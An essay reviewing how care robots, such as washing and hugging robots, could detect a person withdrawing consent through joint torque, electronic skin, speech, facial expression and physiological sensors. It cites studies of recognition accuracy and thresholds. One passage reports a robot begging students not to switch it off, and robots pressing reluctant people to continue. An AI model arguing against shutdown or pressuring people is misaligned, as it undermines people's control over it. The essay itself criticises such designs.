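During one test of a robot arm, people spent about ten seconds showing one another, without words, that something was wrong before one of them stopped the arm. A dancer was leaning back on cushions with their prostheses off when someone played the wrong recorded movement. Seventeen seconds before the stop, the woman holding the stop button shifted her gaze to follow the arm as it sank lower. About nine seconds before the stop, the dancer drew both arms inwards and glanced at her. The man at the control computer made a worried noise and stood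 up. The robot arm then swung towards the dancer's legs, and the woman pressed the button when it came close to their left thigh.

Benford and colleagues suggest that robots might recognise such cues. A robot that had detected the dancer's movement could have stopped several seconds earlier. Some of the cues came from other people in the room, so a robot that monitored only the person it was touching would miss a daughter getting up in alarm. In this case, though, everyone was worried about a collision. A person who is tired of a safe wash might produce much fainter cues, or no visible ones.

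Another improvisation shows that an onlooker's alarm can be misleading. A dancer crouched under the moving arm, and it brushed their back. The colleague with the stop button grimaced, tensed her shoulders and held her hand over it, but did not press. She rightly thought the dancer was taking the risk on purpose; the dancer later called it one of the nicest moments they had had with the robot. Stopping the arm because of her expression would have been a false stop. In the same dance, the dancer seemed to wobble on their prostheses and laid a forearm on top of the robot, which a machine might easily have misclassified as a push.

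The team concluded that whoever holds the button needs to know both the dancer and the robot. In care, this suggests that a relative or regular carer would be a better choice than someone who has just come on shift.

### Why a person may show nothing

People sometimes put up with things because a machine tells them to, as in Berzuk's example of the robot that kept people at a tedious task. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) found in *Please Continue, We Need More Data* that about half the participants obeyed in a series of such experiments, and that the robot's physical form had no effect. At SWPS University in Poland, 63% of participants obeyed a humanoid robot that had them change the extensions of computer files, compared with 75% who obeyed a human supervisor. If someone paused for more than ten seconds, the supervisor took it as reluctance and urged them on. Noticing reluctance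 is not enough, since a robot can also use it as a cue to apply pressure.

Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* describes a more extreme experiment, in which 90% of participants followed every order to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. The figure was the same whether a robot or a professor gave the orders. All these experiments tested whether people would follow instructions, not whether they would tolerate touch, so the percentages do not apply to a bed bath. Still, the results make it risky to assume that an adult who dislikes something will refuse.

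People may hesitate to stop a robot even when the control is in front of them. In a German experiment, 89 students worked with a small humanoid robot and then had to switch it off. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* reports that the robot begged them not to in 43 cases. The World Economic Forum (2018) reports that 13 of those 43 students left it on, and that people took about three times as long to decide when it objected. The students had no urgent need to stop the robot, but the delay is another reason not to let a robot argue with someone who wants it to stop.

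People can hide distress from other people as well as from machines. All ten people interviewed by Höglund and colleagues wanted their dentist to know they were afraid, but some hid it because they were ashamed or did not want to be a burden. Some kept very still and cooperated as well as they could, hoping the treatment would end sooner. A robot might record such a session as a complete success.

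Fear can also make a person physically unable to respond. *Structural Validity of the Tonic Immobility Scale* describes tonic immobility as a temporary state in which a person cannot move, has stiff muscles, feels little pain and barely reacts to their surroundings. In *I did not scream. i could not; i was terrified*, women who had survived rape said they had been unable to move or scream, and one said she had known what was happening throughout. *Unconscious or for Other Reasons Incapable of Resisting* examined 67 Norwegian court verdicts on sexual assault, 11 of which mention a freeze reaction. A physician told one court that the reaction was involuntary. The woman in that case was stiff with fear, but she also turned away and said something like "stop", so freezing does not always rule out other signals. These are accounts of violence, and they don't show how often people freeze during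 ordinary care. Being washed could plausibly cause the same reaction in someone who has been assaulted, and a robot might then meet unusually little resistance.

Sedation and paralysis remove signals more predictably. Some of the dental patients asked for sedation and left every decision to the dentist. A sedated person may be unable to show that they have changed their mind. Someone with quadriplegia may be fully alert and able to object in words, but the stillness of their arms doesn't show that they are content.

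A person may not know how to stop the robot, or may be unsure whether they have succeeded. A participant in the eye-tracking study complained that the emergency stop was badly positioned. In the dance workshop, the woman who pressed the button was afraid she had not pressed it properly, and the team concluded that people should practise beforehand.

A better control can help some people who would otherwise keep quiet. Rotevatn, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a handheld communication tool for children and youths*, studied 121 dental patients aged 6 to 25, about half of whom held a soft device they could squeeze. A light squeeze played calm music to show mild discomfort, and a hard squeeze set off an alarm signalling the dentist to pause. The staff adjusted the pressure levels to each patient's grip, and the patients practised first.

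Afterwards, patients with the device found it easier to speak up, especially those who had expected to find it hard. Under the researchers' statistical model, a patient who had rated speaking up at 3 out of 10 beforehand would gain about 1.7 points, but one who had rated it at 9 would gain only about 0.1. The study measured what patients felt, not whether dentists stopped sooner. A similar device might suit a bed bath, because people can report discomfort before they feel ready to refuse. It would not help anyone who freezes or cannot grip.

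The timings below are rough estimates, apart from those for glances and guarding, which come from the one incident in the dance workshop.

| Signal | Typical timing | Who cannot produce it | Likely confusions | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Often before a push | People who cannot speak, are sedated or have something in their mouth | Answering a question; talking to someone else | Human care; robot obedience experiments |
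| Cries | Within about a second of pain or surprise | Deeply sedated people; some people who freeze | Cold soap; habitual shouting | Human care |
| Pushing or leaning away | Sometimes only after words have failed | People with paralysis, great weakness or trapped arms | Keeping balance; reaching for something; a playful shove | Human care; virtual robot |
| Letting go | At any point, sometimes before open refusal | People who are not holding anything | Tired hand; finished task | Human care |
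| Pulling back a limb | At once if it hurts, or as contact nears a private area | People with paralysis or a limb in the robot's grip | Cramp; helping with the wash | Human care |
| Flinching | Under a second after a surprise | People with paralysis or deep sedation | Startle at a noise or sudden movement | Robot arm approaching people |
| Stiffening | As contact begins or moves; may last for minutes | People with flaccid paralysis or deep sedation | Cold; effort; spasticity | Human care; accounts of assault |
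| Turning the face | Before or alongside stronger signals | People who cannot move their neck | A visitor; a clock; boredom | Human care |
| Glancing at others or drawing the arms in | About 9 seconds before the stop in one incident | People who cannot see or cannot move their arms | Curiosity; getting comfortable | Dancers with robot arms |
| Silence or unusual stillness | From the start, or after earlier signals have failed | People who make involuntary sounds or movements | Relaxation; sleep; concentration | Human dental care; accounts of assault |

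## Sensing resistance and release through touch

When the woman in bed pushes the pad away, pulls back her arm or stiffens, the force between her body and the robot changes. The robot can measure that change even if she is facing the wall and running water drowns out her voice. Whether it detects the change depends partly on where she pushes.

### Where a robot can feel a push

A joint torque sensor, built into one of the robot's joints, measures the turning force, or torque, there in newton-metres (Nm). A push on the arm exerts torque on the joints between the point of contact and the base, so a few sensors can cover the whole arm. The readings depend on how far the push is from each joint. A push of 40 newtons, about the weight of a four-kilogram object, produces 20 Nm at a joint half a metre away but only 4 Nm at a joint 10 centimetres away. A push near the robot's shoulder may therefore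 have to be several times as hard to get the same response.

Many robots have a force sensor at the wrist, just behind the tool. It typically measures force along three axes and torque around them. Because little of the robot lies beyond the sensor, it can precisely measure how hard a washing pad is pressing, but it can't detect contact on the rest of the arm. It would have missed every touch to the shoulders in Crowder and colleagues' experiment.

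Pressure-sensitive skin on the outside of a robot detects contact wherever it is fitted, regardless of how much leverage the contact has on the robot's joints. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025) notes that such skin is difficult to fit to curved surfaces, wire up, power and protect from knocks. A robot can also trigger its own skin by moving. *Learning Whole-Body Human-Robot Haptic Interaction in Social Contexts* (Campbell and Yamane, 2020) describes a two-armed hugging robot with 61 force sensors in its padding, some of which registered contact when the robot's own movements deformed the padding.

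With any of these sensors, pushing raises the measured force, while pulling away or letting go lowers it. Software that looks only for a rise will miss someone who slides their arm out from under the pad.

### The momentum observer

A torque reading includes the torque the motors use to hold the arm up, speed it up, slow it down and overcome friction. Engineers want only the external torque, which comes from outside contact. The simplest method, which Song and colleagues use, is to predict the torque for the arm's current movement with a mathematical model and subtract it from the measured torque. But the prediction requires the arm's acceleration, which robots usually have to calculate from changes in position, and this calculation magnifies noise in the readings.

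The momentum observer is a standard method that avoids this. It starts from the equation of motion for the arm:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) + f(q̇) = τ + τ_ext

Here q is the list of joint angles, q̇ their speeds and q̈ their accelerations. M is the inertia matrix, which describes how hard the arm is to accelerate in its present pose. Cq̇ is the torque caused by moving links swinging one another around, g is the torque due to gravity, and f is the torque due to friction. τ is the torque from the motors, and τ_ext is the external torque.

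The arm's momentum is p = M(q)q̇, so its rate of change is ṗ = Mq̈ + Ṁq̇, where Ṁ is the rate at which the inertia matrix changes. If engineers write C in its usual form, Ṁ equals C + Cᵀ, where Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped. Substituting this and the equation of motion gives

ṗ = τ + τ_ext + Cᵀq̇ − g − f

The acceleration has disappeared. The robot can measure or calculate everything on the right except τ_ext, so it can keep a running total of the momentum the arm ought to have and compare it with the momentum the arm does have:

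r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τ + Cᵀq̇ − g − f + r) ds ]

In this equation r is the estimate of external torque, t is the time since the observer started, s stands for each moment between 0 and t, and K is the observer's gain, in units of "per second". Differentiating it gives ṙ = K(τ_ext − r), which means that the estimate moves towards the true external torque, and does so faster when K is larger. If someone suddenly starts to push and keeps pushing steadily, and t now runs from the start of the push, the estimate is

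r(t) = τ_ext(1 − e^(−Kt))

and it crosses a threshold θ at time

t = (1/K) × ln(τ_ext / (τ_ext − θ))

provided that the push is stronger than the threshold. Suppose the gain is 25 per second and the woman pushes with 20 Nm. The estimate crosses a 5 Nm threshold after about 12 milliseconds and a 15 Nm threshold after about 55. A frail person who can manage only 4 Nm crosses neither, however long they push.

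| Steady push | Push at half a metre | Time to cross 5 Nm | Time to cross 15 Nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Nm | 8 N | Never | Never |
| 6 Nm | 12 N | 72 ms | Never |
| 20 Nm | 40 N | 12 ms | 55 ms |
| 40 Nm | 80 N | 5 ms | 19 ms |

The higher threshold delays the response to the 20 Nm push by only 44 milliseconds, which hardly matters if the pad then takes a second or two to leave her skin. A much bigger problem is that weaker people can't push hard enough to reach the threshold. A higher gain doesn't help them, because it only makes the estimate reach 4 Nm sooner, and it also lets through more noise.

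Lowering the threshold helps, but it has to stay above the errors in the model. If the pad soaks up half a kilogram of water that the model leaves out, the extra weight adds about 2.5 Nm at a joint half a metre away, more than half of the frail person's push. It could also cancel part of a push in the opposite direction. The robot therefore needs to weigh the pad from time to time.

To avoid reacting to brief errors, engineers can combine a low threshold with a short wait. Song and colleagues' detector smooths its readings and registers contact only after several in a row have crossed the threshold. It registers the end of contact only after several in a row have fallen back below it. With a threshold of 3 Nm, a 4 Nm push would cross after 55 milliseconds. If the robot then waited 200 milliseconds to rule out a momentary error, it would still respond in about a quarter of a second. A carer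 could also ask the woman to push the arm before the wash and set the threshold below what she can manage, as the dental staff in Rotevatn and colleagues' study adjusted a squeezable device to each patient's grip.

Resistance is harder to detect with a washing robot because its pad is already touching the person being washed. This contact produces external torque even when she is content. She and the pad press on each other equally hard, so the force alone cannot show whether the pad has moved into her or she has pushed back. The software has to compare the measured force with the force expected at that point in the stroke. It can also check the pad's position, since a pad that has moved off its path and away from her body has probably been pushed.

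### How HuggieBot lets go

HuggieBot is a series of hugging robots from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and ETH Zürich. The first version required people to put a hand on one particular spot on the robot's back to be able to end the hug, which did not come naturally to everyone. *The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) describes version 2.0, a human-sized robot with padded arms and an inflated torso, and argues that a hugging robot should let go reliably wherever the person's arms are.

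As the arms of version 2.0 close around the person, each shoulder joint stops when its torque reaches 10 Nm, and each elbow stops at 5 Nm. The arms open if the person then leans back and the torque at any of these joints passes 20 Nm, equivalent to a 40 N push half a metre from the joint. They also open if the person takes their hands off the robot's back, because the pressure in an air chamber there falls towards its starting level. Neither method requires a button or responds to speech.

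Thirty-two people aged 21 to 60 tried the hugging robot. Each had eight hugs, covering every combination of three features: whether the robot started the hug when it saw them approach, whether it adjusted its arms to their size, and whether it let go on their cue. They then had about 16 more hugs each, and the robot gave more than 850 in total. People used both ways of ending a hug.

Letting go on cue did not significantly change ratings of safety, naturalness, enjoyment, friendliness or social intelligence. Adjusting to the person's size improved all of them except safety. Yet 17 of the 32 participants said they preferred the hugs they could end themselves. The design of the comparison may explain the difference. In the other hugs, the robot let go one second after closing its arms, and people complained that this was too short. None of those hugs held anyone for long, so the ratings provide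 little evidence of how much people would mind a robot that did not let go when they wanted it to.

The 850 hugs are good evidence that the mechanism works for willing adults who have practised with it. Block and colleagues counted successful hugs but did not report how many releases came late or by mistake, so their results don't give a rate of missed withdrawals or false stops. The participants had also volunteered to hug a robot, and an experimenter had explained beforehand how to end a hug.

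The published pressure thresholds look wrong. According to Block and colleagues, the robot registers a hug when the chamber pressure rises to 50 kilopascals (kPa) above its starting level, and a release when it falls back to 10 kPa above that level. *HuggieBot*, the doctoral thesis on the project (Block, 2021), repeats both figures. But normal air pressure is only about 100 kPa, so a hug would have to raise the pressure by half an atmosphere, which would take roughly 500 N over a patch of 100 square centimetres. *In the Arms of a Robot* (Block, Seifi and colleagues, 2021) includes recordings from the next version of the robot, in which the pressure stays between 95 and 98 kPa throughout a hug, even when the person squeezes. Thresholds of 50 and 10 pascals would fit those recordings, whereas hectopascals would still be too large, but the correct unit is uncertain. Anyone who copies the design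 should set the thresholds from their own recordings of hugs.

Version 3.0 could rub, pat and squeeze people during a hug, which made the hug harder to end. Block and colleagues initially set the release threshold during these gestures at 60 Nm to prevent accidental releases, but reduced it to 40 Nm because pilot users disliked how hard they had to lean back. The lower threshold was still twice that of a plain embrace and equivalent to 80 N applied at half a metre. During a squeeze of fixed length, leaning back had no effect because the software could not process a release until the squeeze had finished. The robot's gestures lasted about two seconds.

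A person could receive one of these squeezes without doing anything. If the robot detected no gesture for 1.5 seconds, it selected a response at random, with a 57% chance of a squeeze, 22% of a rub and 10% of a pat. Stillness can be a sign of fear, and this robot would probably have responded to it with a squeeze that the person could not interrupt. The 16 people who tested version 3.0 liked its behaviour and rated its responses to their stillness 7.9 out of 10 on average. That seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that people disliked comforting touch from a robot nurse. Block and colleagues think the results differ because their participants had chosen to walk into the hug. This is plausible, but people who choose to start a hug have not necessarily agreed to every squeeze that follows.

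The robot recognised people's gestures with a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, using about one second of data from a pressure sensor and a microphone inside the air chamber. It was right 88% of the time on recordings and 86% in live hugs, but only 54% for one participant. Another participant responded to the researchers' request to squeeze by easing off and then pressing again, which starts exactly like letting go.

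### A hug that could not end

Campbell and Yamane's robot learned to hug from examples. Four people hugged it while a human operator controlled it remotely. The researchers told the participants to take the lead in ending each hug, and when a participant stopped pressing, the operator lowered the robot's arms. The researchers then trained the software on 121 of these hugs. It learned to estimate how far a hug had progressed from the person's posture and the force on the sensors. In a long hug, the estimate paused until the person withdrew their arms, and then the robot let go. Three people tested the robot without the operator, and it responded properly in 54 of 66 hugs.

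One of the awkward cases tested was a hug without contact, in which the person put their arms around the robot but did not touch it. The software waited for pressure that never came, so it never reached the step of letting go. Campbell and Yamane report that the interaction "halts indefinitely until cancelled". Block and colleagues report that the person was trapped until an experimenter stepped in.

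The robot was waiting for the person to break contact, which someone who never made contact cannot do. A person who does not really want the hug may keep their hands off the robot, and then the robot has no cue to let them go. The same could happen to someone whose arms are weak or paralysed, or whose arms the robot has pinned to their sides.

HuggieBot had a milder form of the problem. Block reports that some people in earlier experiments did not press hard enough on its back for it to detect their hands leaving. They could have leaned back to be released, but some forgot, and some panicked when the robot did not let go at once. Version 4.0 ends the hug after three seconds if its arms close fully and the pressure has not risen. Unlike version 3.0, it also keeps watching the approaching person after its arms begin to close, and reopens them if the person stops or walks away.

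The time limit is a good solution, but the robot also squeezes the person just before letting go, because most participants in the previous study had enjoyed squeezes. This extra squeeze is a poor choice for someone who has kept their hands off the robot.

Any detector that waits for contact to end needs a time limit, and the person needs a separate way to stop the robot. If a washing robot is designed to stop when the person lets go of a handle, it should not start until they have gripped it. Engineers also need to consider sensor failure. Some people squeezed HuggieBot 2.0 so hard that they burst its air chamber or forced a valve open. A leak during a hug lowers the pressure and would probably make the robot let go, which is the safer way to fail. A leak before the hug might prevent the robot from detecting the person's hands.

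### Telling a push from a collision

A person may also bump the robot's arm while reaching for a towel, or the arm may hit the bed rail. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence for interpreting contact. The software first detects contact, then works out whether it was intentional, where it happened and what the robot touched, and only then chooses a response.

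The main clue to intention is how the force changes over time. A knock is usually short and sharp, while a deliberate push tends to build up and continue in one direction. Engineers record and label many examples of each, then train a neural network to tell them apart. *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a network that separated intentional from incidental contact on two parts of a robot arm. The paper's own classifier distinguishes taps, pushes and grabs using only the sensors already in the robot's joints. It converts the readings into spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is from moment to moment.

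Their best network was 96% accurate both at detecting contact and at naming the gesture. It did equally well with the arm in a pose that was not in its training data, whereas a similar network that used the raw readings fell from 92% to 71% accuracy at naming gestures. This matters for a washing robot, whose pose changes constantly.

The network was less accurate on pushes than its overall accuracy suggests, and pushes are probably the most important gesture for detecting withdrawn consent. In the familiar pose, it failed on 9.1% of pushes, compared with 1.4% of taps and 2.4% of grabs. It took 45 milliseconds on average to detect the start of contact and 75 to detect the end, but Song and colleagues counted any delay over 150 milliseconds as an error, so these averages may exclude the slowest cases. The training data are also limited because they came from deliberate demonstrations with a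 sensor glove. Crowder and colleagues' 2026 recordings of copied gestures have the same limitation.

Hehli and colleagues' software identified what a robot had hit, distinguishing between a dummy human arm, a plastic tube and an aluminium bar with 91% accuracy in live tests. Each answer required a vote over 8 to 15 successive predictions, which took about 127 to 232 milliseconds. Detecting a push can take as little as a tenth of that time, so a robot that is already touching someone should ease off before it classifies the contact.

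Separating deliberate contact from accidents is useful in a factory, where a worker may tap the robot to give it an instruction, but less useful in care. A woman who jerks her arm in pain may knock the robot without meaning to signal anything. A classifier might label the knock a collision, but she probably wants the pad off her skin. A spastic arm may push steadily against the robot even when the person doesn't object to being washed. The label can help the robot decide what to ask, but it should never be a reason to ignore the contact.

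### When software takes a refusal for a correction

Even if the software correctly recognises a push as deliberate, it may respond in the wrong way. Suppose a worker sees that a robot's arm is about to hit their own and pushes it off course. Many robots give way only during the push and then return to their old path, so the worker has to keep pushing. Song and colleagues' motion planner handles this situation after only a brief push. It estimates the size, direction and location of the force, infers what change the worker wants, and finds a new path.

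The approach assumes that the person and the robot generally have the same ultimate goal, which is reasonable when they are taking a machine apart together. But suppose the woman in bed pushes the pad away from her neck because she does not want it there. A robot that simply gives way will return to her neck when she lowers her hand. A robot that treats her push as a correction responds to it more closely, but may still come back by a route that avoids her hand. In either case, the robot should instead remove her neck from the list of places where she allows it to touch her.

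Force alone often doesn't show what a person means. A push straight back from the skin might mean "stop", "not so hard" or "wait a moment". A second push after the robot has changed its path is stronger evidence of refusal, but by then the robot has already touched the person again against their wishes. *PrioriTouch* likewise had no way to interpret a spoken complaint as "stop". A safer rule for robot-initiated touch is to treat any push against the contact as a possible refusal, move away and ask. Engineers can have the robot treat pushes as path corrections only when it is not touching anyone, or when the person has said beforehand that they want to steer it by hand.

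### How sensitive the skin should be

Contact force takes time to build up, so a more sensitive patch of electronic skin reacts earlier. It also reacts to light, harmless bumps, and each unnecessary stop interrupts the work. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024) measured this trade-off on an industrial arm with 11 air-filled pads that detect changes in pressure. The arm made the motions of picking up and placing an object, and hit an obstacle once in each run.

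They compared four ways of setting the pads. The first gave every pad the highest sensitivity, and the second made the pads on the upper arm less sensitive because that part moves more slowly. The other two adjusted each pad 25 times a second according to the force that a collision would produce:

F = v√k / √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

Here v is the speed of that part of the robot, k is the stiffness of the person's body at the point of impact, m_R is the robot mass involved in the collision, and m_H is the mass of the body part. One version used a rough estimate for m_R, and the other calculated it from the arm's pose and direction of movement. A pad had high sensitivity if F was at least 280 N, medium if F was from 140 N up to 280 N, and low if F was below 140 N.

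When the robot was set to stop on contact, the average run took 9.96 seconds with every pad at its most sensitive, 9.20 with the upper arm less sensitive, 8.04 with the rough estimate of mass and 7.28 with the calculated mass. Using the calculated mass took about a quarter less time than keeping every pad at its most sensitive, largely because the robot didn't stop for contacts that the formula predicted would be mild.

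These settings are sensible for preventing injury, but they could work badly for detecting withdrawn consent. Rustler and colleagues used a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, for the back of the hand, and a body-part mass of 5.6 kilograms. With these values and a robot mass of 10 kilograms, the formula gives about 259 newtons at 0.5 metres per second, so the pad would have medium sensitivity. At 0.1 metres per second, a more likely speed for washing someone, it gives about 52 newtons, and the pad would have low sensitivity. In the simulated version of the experiment, the low setting registered contact only at 95% of the skin's pressure range. A slow, gentle washing robot could therefore be least responsive when a frail woman tries to push it away.

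For a robot like this, the skin's sensitivity should depend on how hard the person can push, and perhaps on where the robot is touching them, with a lower threshold near the neck than on the forearm. The robot's speed and mass could still make its skin more sensitive, but never less sensitive than the person needs. This added sensitivity would make the robot stop more often when bedclothes brushed against its arm.

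## Combining touch, speech and expression into a decision

Suppose a robot is washing a woman in bed when she stiffens, and the torque on its joints rises a little. She may want the wash to end, or the soap may be cold. Touch often cannot show which, so engineers can add a microphone, a camera and sensors that measure her pulse and sweat. These sometimes reveal a refusal that the joint sensors missed, but they all produce errors, and the software still has to choose between carrying on, asking and stopping.

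### Recognising a spoken "stop"

Software can transcribe everything a person says and search the text for a command. It can also run a keyword detector, which checks the sound only for a few chosen words and is usually quicker.

In *VoiceGuard*, Xiao and Cossovich (2026) fitted a wheelchair with an arm that fetches things on request. An online language model interprets the requests, but a keyword detector on a local laptop runs continuously and sends "stop" straight to the arm's controller. The arm halted in all 20 tests, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds between the end of the word and the last joint movement.

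*OpenZilo* (2026) describes a ring with microphones and a motion sensor, whose software transcribed speech before looking for commands. Its users stopped a wheeled, four-legged robot by voice in 48 of 50 attempts, with a median time to a standstill of 1.32 seconds. A washing pad moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel about 13 centimetres in that time, roughly the distance from the shoulder to the neck, compared with about 2 centimetres during the small arm's delay. Part of the difference may be mechanical, since a rolling robot probably takes longer to halt than a small arm. But remote processing alone can easily take a second. In *Reducing Latency in LLM-Based Natural Language Commands Processing for Robot Navigation* (2025), an online language model took about 1.2 to 1.3 seconds on average to respond to a command. Software may also wait to be sure the speaker has finished, although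 *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026) notes that it can process the audio as it arrives instead.

The ring's wearers could also stop the robot by briefly moving their hand upward. This worked in 46 of 50 attempts, with a median delay of 0.49 seconds after the gesture ended, so it might suit someone whose speech is unclear. However, the ten wearers were laboratory members aged 20 to 35, and Xiao and Cossovich also tested their arm only with people from the laboratory.

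Running water may interfere with speech recognition less than it seems. In *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026), when one person spoke to a robot from a metre away, the recogniser got 6.7% of characters wrong in ordinary conditions and 7.2% in loud simulated noise. *PromptKWS* (2026) reports less reassuring results. With no false alarms allowed, its keyword detector missed 14.6% of keywords in noisy speech, and an older detector missed 30.9%. Allowing no false alarms makes sense for a word that wakes up a smart speaker, because the user can say it again. A detector for "stop" should accept some false alarms to miss fewer real commands.

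Some designers have set the balance the other way. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a robot arm that accepts a spoken command only if the recogniser's confidence is above 0.9, and this rule applies to the Korean words for both "emergency stop" and "start". The threshold is a sensible precaution against starting by mistake, but it also means that the arm keeps moving if the recogniser's confidence that somebody has said "stop" is only 0.85.

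Other people's voices cause a different kind of error. In *Speech-to-Trajectory* (2025), a robot following spoken directions reached its target 90.2% of the time when one word was missing, but only 61.5% when the input mixed two speakers. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) found that a good general recogniser can transcribe a command without being able to identify who gave it. The robot needs to know who is speaking before it obeys "wash my neck", because only the woman may authorise that. It can obey "stop" from any voice, since her daughter and her carers may also end the wash, though it will occasionally stop by mistake when someone says the word on television.

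### Voices that software gets wrong

Speech recognisers tend to do worst with the people who are most likely to need a washing robot. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Whisper, a widely used recogniser, on recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to a voice assistant. The word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words as a share of the words spoken, was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for those without cognitive impairment, after allowing for age and other differences. People with dementia spoke more slowly and quietly, and quieter speech led to more errors. The gap was largest for short commands to household devices, such as turning on a light, which are perhaps the closest to "stop".

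The gap would probably be wider among people with advanced dementia. Cohn and colleagues excluded four people with severe impairment, who had trouble reading the sentences aloud. They found no difference between people with mild impairment and people with none. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) tested three recognisers on German recordings and found more errors for people with mild impairment than for people with none, and more still for people with dementia. The German speakers were doing cognitive tests rather than reading from a script, so their hesitations and unfinished answers may explain why the two studies' results differ.

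Accents can also make speech recognition less accurate. Cohn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which recognisers were less accurate for speakers of African American English and for people speaking a second language. They found no effect of race in their own analysis, but only seven of the 83 speakers were Black.

Dysarthria, difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, can make a speech recogniser almost useless. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight people with cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease (ALS). The best services got 1 to 2% of words wrong for mild dysarthria, but every service had a word error rate above 51% for severe dysarthria, even though the speakers wore head-mounted microphones. Newer services may do better,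 but a manufacturer would need to show this with severely affected speakers, because good results for mild dysarthria are almost no evidence of how well a service works for them.

A word error rate does not give the chance of missing "stop", because detecting one word is easier than transcribing whole sentences. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), three people gave a robot arm 30 commands each, and the software misrecognised only some of the longer ones and never missed a "stop". Nobody in these studies measured how often a detector misses "stop" from someone with dementia or severe dysarthria, which is the figure a care home would need.

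### Reading a grimace

One standard index in pain research scores a grimace by adding up measurements of a lowered brow, tightening around the eyes, a wrinkled nose or raised upper lip, and closed eyes. Someone squeezing her eyes shut to keep soap out would also score on this index.

Software has to find a face before it can score its expression. In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) generated 10,710 artificial portraits of young and old people and ran a commercial face-analysis program on them. The program failed to find a face in 1.2% of neutral portraits and 12.4% of portraits showing pain, rising to 29.9% for Black faces in pain. It also missed 6.8% of old faces, compared with 1.2% of young ones. If a robot treats an undetected face as a calm one, it will miss withdrawals of consent in these cases, and the failures are more common when the person is in pain.

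Taati and colleagues also tested a pain detector that compares each picture with a neutral picture of the same person. Given one portrait showing pain and one without it, the detector would score the painful one higher 73% of the time for young faces and 66% for old ones, where guessing would achieve 50%. A retrained version did better on real video of older people, with 79% for care-home residents with severe dementia and 76% for people living independently. Dementia does not seem to make a face unreadable, but a detector at this level will still make many mistakes. The artificial portraits were also easier to score than a bed bath in one respect, because the people in them faced the camera without hats, glasses or hands in the way. The detector cannot score the woman facing the wall because the camera cannot see her face.

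Live systems have similar weaknesses. In *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026) filmed 50 patients recovering from surgery and compared software's pain scores with the patients' own ratings. The software chose the right category, out of four ranging from no pain to severe pain, in 78.5% of assessments, but it recognised only 44% of severe cases. Nobody in the study was over 66, and the researchers excluded anyone with facial paralysis, which is common after a stroke.

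In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) studied 63 people with dementia, whose average age was 84. PainChek is an app that scans the face for three seconds, after which a member of staff scores the person's voice, movement and other behaviour. Its scores correlated with those of an established pain scale at 0.53 when patients were resting and 0.79 after they had moved, where 1 would be a perfect match. The whole assessment takes about a minute, which is fast enough for a nurse deciding whether to offer a painkiller but too slow for a robot with its pad on someone's neck. It also requires a member of staff to be present.

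All these programs check for pain, which is a poor proxy for unwillingness. A person may put up with a sore shoulder because they want to be clean, or may want a wash to end even though it is comfortable.

### Heart rate and sweat

Sensors on the body still work when a person has turned away or cannot speak. They usually measure heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when the skin sweats slightly. Both reflect arousal, meaning bodily activation of any kind, whether from fear, pleasure or walking.

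In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance*, Leven, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured heart rate and skin conductance in 24 people aged 68 to 88. Each person walked beside a humanoid robot in four ways: without contact, holding its wrist, linking arms with it, and resting a forearm on its forearm. Average heart rate was 78.3 beats per minute before the walks and 79.0 during the whole session with the robot, a difference that could easily be chance. Of three skin-conductance measures, only the size of individual responses differed between the four conditions. These responses were slightly larger when people linked arms or rested a forearm on the robot than when they walked without contact, but only if the researchers used sitting still as the baseline.

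Participants rated linking arms lowest overall, at 7.4 out of 10, and forearm contact highest, at 8.9. Skin conductance rose during both, so a robot that backed off at every rise would have interrupted the forearm contact that people liked best. The robot's surface was also warm, which may have affected the readings from the hand.

The participants' behaviour was more informative. When linking arms, they walked about 70% of the way towards the farthest distance the contact allowed, compared with about 50% in the other conditions, and some only pretended to link arms. This robot already had the sensors to measure that. Heart measurements are also slow, since Leven and colleagues averaged heart rate over 30 seconds and its variability over two minutes. They had also hoped to analyse facial expressions, but discarded the video because the lighting varied, the cameras were too far away and people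 looked down as they walked.

*Tactile Interaction with a Humanoid Robot* (Zhou, Kornher and colleagues, 2021) had already reported similar results. It measured the skin conductance of 21 young adults as they touched a Pepper robot, pointed at it or let it touch their hand. Average responses did not differ significantly between the conditions. The responses rose faster when the robot took the initiative but were larger when the person did. Fifteen of the 21 chose the robot's touch on the hand as the friendliest condition, yet it also tied for the most arousing. Chen and colleagues' robot nurse also produced mixed responses. *The persuasive power of robot touch* points out that skin conductance rose in every condition of that experiment, while the faces in its published photographs ranged from amused to fearful.

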